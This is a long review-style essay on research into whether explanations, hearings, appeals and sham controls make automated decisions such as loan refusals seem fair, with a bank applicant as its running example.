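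In another experiment, closer to the bank's situation, Langer and colleagues posted a pointless five-question survey with a cover letter that gave no good reason to answer. Among doctors, 55 per cent returned it if the letter followed a familiar style and 32 per cent if it did not. Among people chosen at random from the telephone directory, 20 per cent returned it with the familiar style and 37 per cent without. The researchers suggested afterwards that these people were used to a different kind of letter. That may be true, but the results are still rather thin evidence that an official-looking form gets compliance by itself.

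In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) adapted the copier experiment to AI. Thirty people with a background in computing used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imagined mother. Ten got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got placebic ones, for instance that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

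Only two of the people without explanations said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who got placebic explanations and all ten who got real ones. Eight people in the placebic group felt they understood how the app processed the data, compared with six in the group that got real explanations. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four people in each of these two groups chose it for the mother, but nobody without an explanation did.

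With ten people in a group, these numbers are only a hint, and Eiband and colleagues present them that way. Their placebic explanation also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, which may have led some people to choose the salad. Still, they soundly advise other researchers to compare a real explanation with a placebic one, and not only with no explanation, to find out whether its content has an effect. Henning and Langenbach's experiment on automated decisions includes a group that receives a placebic explanation.

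Bad explanations can also backfire. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people in an image-recognition task underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some people received "bogus" explanations of an AI's prediction, which sounded plausible but didn't reflect how the system worked. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who got no explanation.

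However, it is easier to guess about songs than about credit models, and people who have a hunch can compare the explanation with it. A language model can also write a paragraph that mentions the freelancer's income, the dates and the sum she asked for, whether or not any of these led to the refusal. Such a paragraph is much harder to recognize as empty than a sentence about what the algorithm needs.

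### Sliders that do nothing

A sham control should be better evidence for the sceptics than a sham reason, because it seems to offer people influence and not just information. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) report an interview study and an online study of such controls. People browsed a social media feed, sometimes with a slider that was supposed to filter posts by popularity but shuffled them at random. They were more satisfied with the feed when they had a control, whether it worked or not.

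In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, put that gain at about one point on a seven-point scale but could not reproduce it. In their main experiment, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with a working slider, a random slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest difference in average satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points on the same scale. Follow-up experiments, in which 123 people browsed their own Twitter feeds, found similarly small effects.

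The original slider may not have been a placebo. Vaccaro and colleagues showed people ten posts at a time, so moving the slider, even at random, brought up posts they would not otherwise have seen. Hsu and colleagues let people scroll for the whole minute, so moving the slider added much less. If this explanation is right, people in the first study were partly responding to a real benefit.

In the newer study, using the random slider slightly raised the estimated chance that someone felt in control, from 8 to 12 per cent. In the follow-up, people who had a slider felt more in control even if they never touched it, but only those who used it enjoyed the feed more. Hsu and colleagues suspect that some people took "I felt in control" to mean that they could have changed the feed, while others took it to mean that they had changed it. The same ambiguity could affect how applicants answer a question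 about influence after a bank has offered them an appeal.

Psychologists have long believed that merely choosing makes people feel in control, for example when they pick their own lottery ticket. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments on this with 10,825 participants. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it improved their chances. People seem harder to fool than the sceptics suppose, at least when they can see that the options are alike. This may not hold for an applicant who types her story into a text box, because she can't see what happens to it.

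Information can also change how much control people feel they have. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, revealed to Facebook users that an algorithm was selecting what they saw. Some had assumed that posts were missing because friends had shut them out. Two to six months later, Eslami and colleagues found that knowing about the algorithm had strengthened users' overall feelings of control on the site, though most were about as satisfied as before.

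The users' sense of control may not have come from information alone, because they also became more active on Facebook once they knew about the algorithm. The feed responds to what people do, so they had some real influence over it, and learning about the algorithm may have shown them how to use that influence. The freelancer has no such influence over a refusal that is already final.

### What it takes to notice

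In 1977 the psychologist Robert Folger described what researchers now call the frustration effect, in which people who come to see their chance to speak as a sham can end up angrier than if nobody had asked for their views. A bank that invites comments and ignores them could therefore do worse than one that invites none. The sceptics can reply that this harms only institutions that get caught, so the risk depends largely on how often people notice.

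The experiments so far don't give a rate, but they show that people easily miss a sham. Hsu and colleagues note that participants in the 2018 study readily explained how even unexpected posts fitted the slider's setting. When the feed did not match their expectations, users often blamed themselves, whether the controls worked or were random. A refused applicant might likewise conclude that she had described her operation badly, even though the bank had never read the description.

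People can even know that a decision-maker is biased and react no worse. *How do people react to negative procedures?* (2005) describes an experiment in which the experimenter had expressed attitudes that favoured another participant. This made reactions more negative only among people who had no chance to speak. For the others, the chance to speak seems to have made up for the bias. A warning may not help much either. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, by the Finnish research centre FCAI, describes an experiment with a sham AI assistant. People did better at recognizing letters when they thought an AI was helping, even after hearing that it was unreliable.

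Having something independent to compare the decision with does help. MacCoun describes a study in which people who had separate evidence that a defendant was innocent thought his conviction was unfair no matter how fair the trial had been. A 1979 experiment by Folger and colleagues found that other people's opinions can also change someone's sense of whether rewards were shared fairly. The freelancer has very little information of this kind. She applies once, doesn't know what happened to similar applicants, and can't see what the decision would have been without her letter.

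A consumer group could test whether a bank's system uses applicants' statements by sending the bank pairs of applications that differ only in the statement about the applicant's circumstances. If the decisions never differ within a pair, the system probably ignores what applicants write in the text box. MacCoun recommends much the same approach to false consciousness in general. Researchers can check whether the signs that people rely on are connected to how the authority decides, without deciding for people what a just outcome would be. A receipt that recorded whether the system had used the applicant's statement would make this check easier, provided that the entry was true, but a bank whose system ignored the statements would have good reason to leave that entry out.

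### Whom acceptance helps

Accepting a refusal can be good for the person refused. If the bank was right and she has no better option, an appeal would waste her time and worry her needlessly. MacCoun notes that psychologists distinguish between changing one's circumstances and adjusting to them, and that healthy people need to do both. But if the bank was wrong and she still has a month to appeal, she has adjusted too early and the bank benefits from its mistake.

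The institution usually gains either way. MacCoun reports a survey of 996 workers who had been fired or laid off. Whether they sued was more strongly related to how they felt their employer had treated them when it let them go than to how much they could expect to win. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal by making sure that workers saw their treatment as honest and respectful. Some of the savings would have come from avoiding hopeless lawsuits, and the rest from not paying compensation that workers were owed.

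A fall in complaints can't show which of these is happening. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and tries three kinds of letter. The numbers below are invented.

| Letter | Wrongly refused who appeal | Rightly refused who appeal | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 20 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 200 |
| Soothing but empty reason | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 100 |
| True and usable reason | 50 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 95 |

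Both of the longer letters cut appeals by about half. The empty reason discourages everyone equally, so it leaves ten more mistakes unchallenged than the bare refusal does. The true reason helps people judge whether to appeal, because those with a weak case can see that it is weak. A manager who looked only at the last column would miss this difference. Finding it would require somebody to review a sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed.

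Satisfaction ratings are no better as a test. People tend to choose a procedure for the result they expect from it but judge it afterwards by how they were treated, so an applicant whom the bank has soothed may be content with a procedure she would have rejected in advance. MacCoun doesn't think it obvious whether the earlier or the later judgment reflects what the applicant really wants, and her contentment alone can't settle the question.

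Defenders of fair procedure can answer that people value a hearing for itself and aren't confused in doing so. In the 1980s, New Jersey introduced informal, non-binding arbitration for small car-accident claims, hoping to reduce the load on its courts. Private settlements fell from 92 to 45 per cent of cases because so many people preferred a hearing. They rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or keeping costs down. They chose the hearing themselves, so it would be odd to call their preference false consciousness. But those hearings produced a verdict on the merits, which litigants could reject, so their choice doesn't show that people would want an imitation of a hearing.

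Some people accept deception for their own good. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 76 per cent of respondents approved of a doctor giving a placebo if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21 per cent thought placebos were never acceptable. But a doctor and a patient both want the patient to recover, whereas the bank may simply want the applicant to go away. Hsu and colleagues think placebo controls on social media are rarely ethical, even though a bad feed usually does less harm than a wrongly refused loan.

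A similar conflict arises in criminal justice. *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012) holds that a justice system gains most when people believe both that its procedures are fair and that its results are just. In the uncommon cases where the system can effectively pursue only one, the article gives priority to its reputation for just results. By that standard, a bank with a limited budget should correct its wrong refusals before it improves the letters that announce them. But a reputation for just results is also a perception, so the sceptics' objection applies to it too.

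The bank may lose little acceptance by being honest, since some of these effects survive when people know the truth. Placebos can help patients who know what they are taking, and the participants who spoke late in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's study knew that the goal was final. The bank could tell the freelancer that her comments will not change this refusal, but that its staff will use them to decide whether the form needs a space for illness. If she appreciates that, she has lost nothing by being told the truth. If the bank can reduce complaints only by letting her think the refusal is still open, it is relying on a mistake that could use up the time she needs to apply elsewhere.

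## Whether having a say works when a machine decides

Most research on having a say concerns judges, managers and police officers, and its results may not carry over to machines. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought courts were distinctive because they let the affected person present proofs and reasoned arguments. If a machine can't respond to arguments, presenting them seems pointless. But people often treat computers much as they treat each other. For example, they rate a computer more favorably when that same computer asks for the rating. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) sets out both views and reports two experiments with about 6,800 Americans.

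### A hearing before an algorithm

Participants read about a man called John Smith who loses his case. In one story, he finds a smudge on the lens of a $2,500 camera and goes to arbitration for a refund. In another, the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asks for bail because his family depends on his income. In the third, a bank teller dies of a heart attack while he is robbing her, and he gets the longest possible sentence for manslaughter. The first experiment, in September 2020, used all three stories with 1,710 people. The second, in March 2021, used only the bail story with 5,086 people.

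Each participant read one version, in which either a human or an algorithm made the decision and John either had a hearing or did not. The text described both deciders as highly competent. When the algorithm decided and John had a hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider. Participants also read that the algorithm could judge his credibility and emotions this way.

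The versions also differed in interpretability, Chen and colleagues' term for whether the decider's reasoning was easy to retrace, like a flowchart, or too complex to describe in simple terms. Interpretability in this sense is different from giving John a reason for the decision. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the procedure was fair.

| Change in the procedure | Effect in the first experiment | Effect in the second experiment |
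|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is easy to retrace | +0.31 | +0.30 |

All six effects were statistically significant. A hearing therefore made an algorithm's decision seem fairer to these readers, but not enough to close the fairness gap between human and automated decisions. The average ratings in the second experiment, calculated from the published regression, show how much it helped.

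| Decider | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

An algorithm that held a hearing still scored 0.29 points lower than a human who did not. Each group had about 1,250 people, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues found that people rated an algorithm about as fair as a human only when the algorithm both held a hearing and reasoned in a way people could retrace, and the human did neither. They call this "algorithmic offsetting". This is useful if the alternative is an official with no time for hearings, and they point out that hearings before a machine may be cheaper to provide. But a human who also held a hearing and reasoned clearly would again be rated much fairer than the algorithm.

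It is less clear whether a hearing helps a machine decision-maker as much as a human one. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference, but the hearing helped the human more in both experiments (0.47 points versus 0.13 in the first, and 0.36 versus 0.23 in the second). The average difference, weighted toward the larger experiment, is about 0.17 points, just short of statistical significance. Part of a hearing's value may well depend on whether the decision-maker is human.

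The wording of the stories could have raised or lowered the measured effect of a hearing. In the versions without a hearing, participants read that such hearings sometimes take place, that John did not get one, and what he could have explained at it. John had therefore missed out on something others received, which probably looks worse than a procedure that never includes hearings. But about a fifth of participants later misremembered whether John had a hearing, so the effect on attentive readers was probably larger than the average effect.

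These results fit the instrumental view, because John spoke before the decision and the algorithm was going to consider what he said. They also fit the version of the relational view in which an institution can show respect through a machine. To separate the two, some participants would have to read that John spoke too late to affect the decision, as some students did in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's goal-setting experiment. The results do count against the claim that people see no point in addressing a machine.

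Chen and colleagues also examined why people rated the algorithm lower. Beliefs about its accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, and beliefs about whether it considered all the relevant facts for 27 per cent. Whether the decider understood John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to make his arguments for only 2 per cent.

These percentages depend on strong assumptions that the researchers say they can't verify. If the percentages are roughly right, participants rated the algorithm lower mainly because they doubted it would decide the case correctly, even though the text had praised its abilities. A bank might then close more of the gap by showing that its system is accurate than by adding a hearing, though that would still raise ratings.

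The freelancer's dispute with her bank most resembles the story about the camera, because both concern money and a private company. That story got the lowest fairness ratings of the three, whether a human or an algorithm decided. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may trust private arbitration less than public courts. The effect of a hearing did not differ significantly between the stories, so offering one would probably raise a bank's fairness ratings about as much as a court's, though the bank's would start lower.

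### An appeal after a refused loan

A bank may prefer to offer appeals instead of hearings, because only people who object will appeal. European law already requires some lenders to let applicants contest automated refusals. But an appeal may not give people the same sense of having had a say as a hearing does.

In the experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, 267 people each read and judged one of 24 versions of Kim's refused loan. Kim wanted the money for either a house or a holiday. In some versions, the bank explained the refusal by giving the weight of each factor and the changes that would have led to approval. In some, an employee checked the decisions the system was unsure about. Kim had one of two kinds of appeal or none. The researchers registered eleven hypotheses in advance and used a strict threshold for significance because they were testing so many.

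Being able to contest the refusal raised ratings of procedural fairness (partial eta squared = 0.14), and the explanation raised ratings of informational fairness (0.22). Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that one factor accounts for, excluding variation due to the other factors, so being able to contest the refusal accounted for 14 per cent of the remaining variation in procedural fairness ratings. The employee's checks had no detectable effect on procedural fairness ratings.

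Yurrita and colleagues also expected the explanation to change how much contestability mattered, but it did not. The data were about thirteen times as likely without such an interaction as with one. This counts against the instrumental view, which holds that an explanation makes an appeal more valuable by showing the applicant what to argue. However, the participants were not appealing decisions of their own, so they may not have thought about how Kim would use the explanation.

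Being able to appeal also raised procedural fairness about as much whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, although participants agreed that a house was more serious.

The results for appeals are less encouraging when the items in the procedural score are considered separately. This analysis is exploratory because Yurrita and colleagues did not preregister it. The scale runs from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

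| What Kim can do after the refusal | Kim could express views | Kim had influence over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Send objections and new information to the same system | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a human for a new decision on the existing file | −0.65 | −1.30 |

With an appeal, participants disagreed less strongly that Kim had a voice, but on average they still disagreed. Ratings of influence rose by less than half a point. Because the procedural score averages seven items, the gains in voice and influence together raised it by only about 0.2 points.

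Most of the improvement came from the item on whether the outcome could be corrected, where partial eta squared was 0.46, compared with 0.10 for voice. This is unsurprising, since the item measures what the researchers varied. An applicant who knows she can appeal may believe the outcome can be corrected but not feel that anyone has heard her.

In one kind of appeal, a human reviewer would look only at the existing file, so Kim could not add anything. Yet participants rated Kim's voice no lower than in the appeal that allowed objections and new information. On the instrumental view, they should have rated it clearly higher when Kim could speak. Perhaps participants assumed that a human would listen, or they counted asking for a review as a way of having a say. Whatever the reason, their ratings of voice poorly reflected how much process control Kim had.

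The human reviewer did score higher on one item, which asked whether the procedure was ethical. So people may have moral reasons for wanting a person involved in an appeal, even if they don't think it gives the applicant more influence.

All this suggests that an appeal is a weak substitute for being heard beforehand, at least for giving people a sense of voice. Someone who appeals has to find the time and the arguments to overturn a decision, instead of speaking while the question is still open. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's students likewise gave higher ratings when they could speak before the decision than after it. But no version of Kim's story in Yurrita and colleagues' experiment included a hearing before the refusal, so the experiment can't show how much better one would have been.

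The study does show that people don't see filling in a form as having a say. Kim had given the bank ten pieces of information before the refusal, including income, education and the purpose of the loan, yet participants rated Kim's voice at −1.84 when there was no appeal. The freelancer's bank therefore shouldn't expect her to feel heard just because she entered her income on a form.

### Why studies of appeals disagree

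People responded more favorably to appeals in a newer study of an AI system that approves loans. Chuan, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, found that being able to appeal a refusal significantly improved ratings of procedural and informational justice. Explaining the decision with a decision tree also improved both.

An opportunity to appeal improved applicants' ratings of the information they got, which is curious because an appeal doesn't by itself tell them why the bank refused them. A good impression of one part of a procedure may spread to the rest. If so, a higher score on one scale isn't necessarily evidence about that aspect alone. For example, a higher rating for voice could reflect general approval of the bank.

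An earlier experiment, *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020), tested several forms of appeal against content moderation decisions on social media. Yurrita and colleagues report that none of them improved people's perceptions of fairness. Vaccaro also led the 2018 study of sliders that did nothing.

How researchers measure fairness could explain part of this disagreement. Yurrita and colleagues' procedural fairness score includes the item on correcting the outcome, so an appeal raises the score almost by definition. A measure without that item might not change at all.

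People may also judge the option to appeal differently once they use it. Vaccaro and colleagues studied how users experience contesting a decision, while Kim's readers learned only that the option existed. An appeal probably looks better before people have to write it and wait for an answer. The remark in the title of Vaccaro and colleagues' paper also suggests an instrumental explanation. People who believe the company will do what it wants have little reason to value a chance to object.

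The design of an appeal seems to matter more when people can compare several. Yurrita and colleagues describe a study by Lyons and others in which the same participants judged different appeal processes. They thought a process that accepted new information was the fairest, because it gave the person a voice. When they had to make trade-offs, they cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who carried it out.

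Kim's readers each saw only one version and rated the two appeals about equally on procedural fairness. A refused applicant also sees only one procedure, so the readers' ratings are probably the better guide to how she would react. But the comparison by Lyons and others may be a better guide to which procedure she would choose if she understood the options.

### Changing the result

Hearings and appeals leave the decision with somebody else, but Lee and colleagues gave people decision control, using goods they could take home. Their 71 participants worked in 23 groups of two to seven. Each group had to divide food items worth one to five dollars, such as crisps and chocolate bars. Participants used points to show how much they wanted each item, and then Spliddit, a website that applies mathematical rules of fair division, allocated the food.

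Participants rated the fairness of the result three times on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the first rating after seeing the allocation, and the second after reading how the algorithm worked and seeing a table of everyone's points and items. Before the third, each person could try out other allocations, and the group discussed whether to change the result.

| Stage | Fairness of own share | Fairness of the division for the group |
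|---|---|---|
| After the algorithm's allocation | 5.38 | 4.79 |
| After the explanation | 5.19 | 5.04 |
| After the chance to change it | 6.00 | 5.92 |

Lee and colleagues published separate averages for people who were initially satisfied and people who were less satisfied. The figures above combine the two groups because people who begin with an extreme rating often move towards the middle when asked again, whatever happens in between.

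Some participants were relieved when the explanation showed that others had received things they wanted. Other participants learned that a member of the group had done much worse than they had, or that the algorithm followed an idea of fairness they didn't share. Twelve concluded that a bad result was the fault of whoever had entered the points, not the algorithm. One said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". A bank's explanation could likewise lead the freelancer to blame herself because she had entered the income figure, even though she had not decided how the bank would use it.

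The chance to change the allocation helped much more than the explanation did. Only about a fifth of the groups changed anything, but ratings rose in the other groups too. Some participants said that trying alternatives had convinced them no better division was possible. They used their decision control to check the algorithm's work, which gave them information that the explanation alone had not.

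However, the experiment can't show how much of the rise came from control. Participants got the chance to change the result and to discuss it at the same time, and many said the discussion helped them understand what the others wanted and why. One gave up her claim to an item after hearing that somebody else wanted it for a flight. Every group also went through the stages in the same order. No comparison group discussed the result without being able to change it, so discussion alone might have raised the final ratings.

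The explanation sometimes made the control harder to use. Eleven participants found it difficult to go against the algorithm's scores. In one group, two people agreed that one would give the other an item. A third then pointed out how much the giver's total would fall, and the group left the allocation as it was, even though the giver didn't mind. Others felt unable to complain about their share when the table showed that they had done well. People may therefore hesitate to use the control they have when an official-looking number seems conclusive.

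Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied a smaller kind of control, the ability to modify an algorithm's forecasts. People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. In three studies with rewards for good forecasts, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. They were much more likely to choose the algorithm's forecasts if they could modify them, and they forecast better as a result.

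Participants still preferred the modifiable algorithm when they could make only very small changes. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result, but not necessarily more of it. If people valued control only for what it can change, they should value a larger power to correct the algorithm more than a smaller one. Perhaps they mainly want to be able to fix an obvious error, and a small correction seems enough for that.

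These participants knew how far they could change the forecast, and their changes were real, unlike those made with the random slider. This weakens any claim by the sceptics that the result is good news for institutions that want to give up as little control as possible.

Both studies are more relevant to people who delegate tasks than to refused applicants. Someone who sends an AI agent to order supplies can decide whether to use it, as the forecasters could. She might rely on it more if she could adjust each order slightly before the agent placed it. The freelancer can't choose whether her bank uses a scoring system, and the bank won't let her change its decision.

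### Readers and people with something to lose

These experiments don't establish that decision control works better than a hearing or an appeal, because a comparison between them can't separate the effect of control from the effect of caring about the result. Participants who could change a result had something of their own at stake, even if it was only a chocolate bar or a reward for a good forecast, whereas those who rated hearings and appeals for John Smith and Kim were reading about somebody else.

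Yurrita and colleagues had a good reason to use a fictional applicant, since people tend to call a decision fair when it favours them. But they acknowledge that participants might have reacted differently if their own applications had been refused. Like the observers of the espionage trial, readers of Kim's story may have missed differences that would matter a lot to someone directly affected.

It is hard to say whether a real applicant would value an appeal more or less than these readers did. She has more to gain from it, so on the instrumental view she should value it more. But she may notice that the appeal goes back to the same system, or that the reviewer won't look at anything new, and value it less. She would also be angrier than a reader who is being paid for a few minutes' work.

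These studies also provide little evidence about whether people abide by unwelcome automated decisions. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may be less inclined to follow the law if they think machine judges are unfair, but they measured only opinions and relied on earlier research to link perceived fairness to compliance. The trials with police officers show that this link is uncertain even for human authorities. Dietvorst and colleagues observed people choosing whether to use an algorithm, which doesn't show whether they would abide by its decision if it refused them something.

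### A machine that answers back

The computer in John Smith's hearing only transcribed what he said. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments before most people had used a chatbot, so their participants had little reason to imagine a machine that could hold a conversation. A bank could now use a language model to ask the freelancer why her income fell last year, request a letter from her surgeon, and check that it had interpreted her answers correctly.

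In answer to open questions, 47 of Yurrita and colleagues' 267 participants asked for a way to discuss the decision with a person. They hoped that a person would show compassion or reconsider a borderline case. An equal number valued the speed of a process without humans. Yurrita and colleagues suggest designing the process for contesting decisions as a dialogue instead of a plain appeal. A conversation with a model could be fast, but it might not satisfy people who want compassion from a person.

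Such a conversation could give the freelancer real process control by bringing out facts the form missed, if the lending system could use them. But she would find it hard to tell whether it had. A text box gives an applicant no evidence that anyone has considered her views, which was Tyler's condition for voice to matter. A model can reply with an accurate summary of her story and a sensible question about it, and she might reasonably take this as a sign that the bank had considered her circumstances, even if the summary never reached the system that decided. Chen and colleagues warn of a similar danger, in which an institution holds extensive hearings that never change the outcome.

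An experiment could test this with people applying for something real, such as a small grant. Some would have no chance to comment, some would get a text box, and others would talk to a model. Only half of those who could comment would have their comments considered in the decision. The researchers would need ethical approval for the deception and would have to tell participants about it afterwards. They could ask everyone how much influence they expected to have, and later record who accepted a refusal and who appealed.

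On the instrumental view, talking to a model should work better than the text box only if people expect it to have more influence on the decision. On the institutional version of the relational view, the conversation could help even people who knew the decision was final, as long as they took the conversation as a sign that the institution respected them. The sceptics would expect applicants to feel equally heard whether or not what they said was considered in the decision.

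## Whether explanations of automated decisions raise acceptance or a sense of control

Hearings and appeals take time because someone or something has to consider what people say. Adding a reason to the refusal letter is quicker, and the law often requires one anyway. A good reason can make an automated refusal seem much fairer. Researchers have rarely asked people whether it also gives them a sense of control, so that effect is less clear.

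### Five versions of a refusal letter

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) recruited 4,250 people in Germany to match the population aged 18 to 69 in age, gender and education. Each participant read about three people whose requests public authorities refused. A refugee from Afghanistan living in a reception centre in Cologne asks to move to one in Hamburg, where his sister lives. A mother wants a place for her daughter in a bilingual daycare centre within walking distance. A graduate in business psychology applies for a master's degree in psychology.

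All three get a refusal letter. About half of the participants read letters signed by an official called Meyer, and the rest read letters stating that no human had taken part in the decision. There were five kinds of reason for refusal, and each participant saw the same kind in all three letters. In the mother's case, the five reasons read roughly as follows.

| Kind of reason | What the letter adds to the refusal |
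|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Empty | The authority allocates places under the applicable regulations |
| Abstract rule | Places depend on the capacity of the centres she chose, so that children get care near home from the date they need it |
| Causal | The abstract rule, and the fact that none of those centres has a free place |
| Counterfactual | The abstract rule, and the statement that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away |

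A causal explanation gives the facts that led to the result, while a counterfactual explanation describes how those facts would have to differ to change it. Developers can produce counterfactuals for a complex model without explaining its inner workings. The EU's Court of Justice suggested roughly counterfactual explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the person, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised that average compared with no reason, and how much lower the average still was for automated decisions than for human ones. The figures for the second comparison come from a regression that includes both automated and human decisions.

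| Kind of reason | Gain when an official decides | Gain when a machine decides | Human-automation fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Abstract rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Causal | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.19 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

All the gains were statistically significant, but only reasons specific to the individual case significantly narrowed the gap. A machine that gave such a reason also scored 0.5 to 0.6 points higher than an official who gave none. In Chen and colleagues' American experiment, by contrast, a machine that held a hearing still scored lower than a human who did not. The stories and countries differ too much to prove that a specific reason raises scores more than a hearing does, but giving specific reasons may well be the better use of a small budget.

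The reasons made the refusals seem less unfair, but even the best-explained automated decisions averaged just under 3.9, slightly below the midpoint of the scale. With individual reasons, the gap almost disappeared in the university scenario but remained clear in the daycare scenario. In the refugee scenario it was still about 0.2 points, too small to be statistically significant in a single scenario.

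The results for the empty reason partly support the sceptics. It produced about a quarter of the gain from a causal explanation when a machine decided, and about half when an official did. When an official refused the student, the empty reason did as well as the individual reasons and better than the rule alone. The rule in that letter was long and cited a section of the admission regulations, which may have put readers off. But the phrase "applicable regulations" does convey some information, because it implies that the authority followed a rule.

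When a machine made the decision, most of the benefit came from explaining the individual case. Adding this explanation to the abstract rule raised fairness ratings by a further 0.74 points if the reason was causal. This is roughly what the informational view predicts if people know less about how a program decides than about how an official does. The letters mentioned neither a hearing nor an appeal, so people didn't need any influence over the decision to rate it as fairer. However, an individual reason also suggests that the authority paid attention to the person, which is what people want to know according to the relational view.

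The result raises a problem for German administrative law, which normally requires authorities to give reasons. As Henning and Langenbach point out, the law allows exceptions for automated decisions, the ones that gained most from reasons.

### Why the more useful reason was not fairer

On the instrumental view, people should often value a counterfactual more than a causal explanation because it tells them what to change. Henning and Langenbach found no overall difference between the two, and the results for individual scenarios fit the instrumental view even less well.

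| Scenario | Gain from the causal reason | Gain from the counterfactual reason | What the counterfactual suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee | 0.63 | 0.80 | He could have moved if his wife or child lived in Hamburg, instead of his sister |
| Daycare | 1.46 | 1.06 | She could have had an offer further from home |
| University | 0.96 | 0.90 | She could have had a place with ten credit points in biological psychology, instead of eight |

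These gains combine results for human and automated decisions. The difference between the counterfactual and the causal reason was statistically significant only for the daycare place, where the counterfactual did worse, although the mother could act on hers more easily than the others could act on theirs. The refugee could not act on his counterfactual, but readers rated it at least as highly as the causal reason.

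The mother's counterfactual letter may have sounded like a reproach. She works from home and asked for a centre she could walk to, and the letter implies that she should have been less particular. The causal letter is more like an excuse, because an authority can't offer places that don't exist. Excuses did better in Shaw and colleagues' meta-analysis. This interpretation is speculative because the letters also differ in other ways.

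Counterfactuals had better results in another experiment, by Warren and others on legal driving limits, which Henning and Langenbach cite. People trusted a system more when it gave counterfactuals than when it gave causal explanations. Also, the German participants were reading about strangers, so they had no use for advice on how to apply next time.

### Experiments that found weaker effects

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared four ways of explaining an algorithm's decision to British participants, using cases such as refused loans and expensive car insurance. The first listed how strongly each factor had counted for or against the person. The second gave a counterfactual, such as how much less a driver would have had to drive at night to get the cheapest rate. The third described a similar past customer and what had happened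 to her. The fourth gave the success rates of people of the same age, sex or habits.

In one study, 325 people each saw one style of explanation or none, and the style made little difference to their ratings of fairness. In a separate study, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same applicant, as if four lenders or insurers had turned him down. Their ratings varied considerably by style, and the comparison with a past customer was rated lowest.

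These results need not contradict the German ones, because the tests that Binns and colleagues report compare the four styles with each other, not with the group that got no explanation. Henning and Langenbach also found little difference between their two styles of individual reason. Binns and colleagues' participants had already read a list of facts about the applicant, such as age and driving record, so the explanation may have given them less new information. The British study also had 65 people per group, compared with more than 400 in Germany, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

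The study in which each person saw a single version is the better guide for most applicants, as it is for appeals. But an applicant who tries several lenders in a week might compare their letters, and a vague one could then annoy her more than it would have on its own.

A 2021 experiment by Schlicker and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the German results. They asked 209 health-care workers to imagine that a human or an automated system had turned down their request for leave. Explanations improved informational fairness only when a human had decided, whereas in Germany individual reasons helped more when a machine had decided. People may expect a manager to explain a refusal, and think badly of one who doesn't, but not expect an explanation from scheduling software. The explanations also appealed to general principles, such as treating everyone equally, so they were closer to the abstract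 rule in the German letters than to the individual reasons. With about 35 people in each of six groups, the study was unlikely to detect an effect as small as the abstract rule's.

Kizilcec's 2016 experiment used real grades, which students on an online course gave each other and an algorithm then adjusted. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they were told how the algorithm worked. Giving them more detail removed that benefit. The amount of explanation made no difference to students who got the grade they expected, which fits the general pattern that procedures matter more after bad news.

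In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) also varied how much information participants received, this time about an automated system for approving loans. The explanations could include the relevant factors, the importance of each factor, and counterfactuals, and some participants got the same explanations as others plus more. Both the amount of information and people's opinion of their own knowledge of AI affected how adequately informed they felt. People who felt better informed also found the system more trustworthy. In their comments, participants asked for explanations that were consistent with each other and for advice they could follow.

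Too much detail can lower trust even if people feel better informed. An applicant who learns that a bank counted her postcode against her may feel that she has been told enough, but she now has a reason to distrust the bank. In a study that measured only whether people found the information adequate, this explanation would count as a success.

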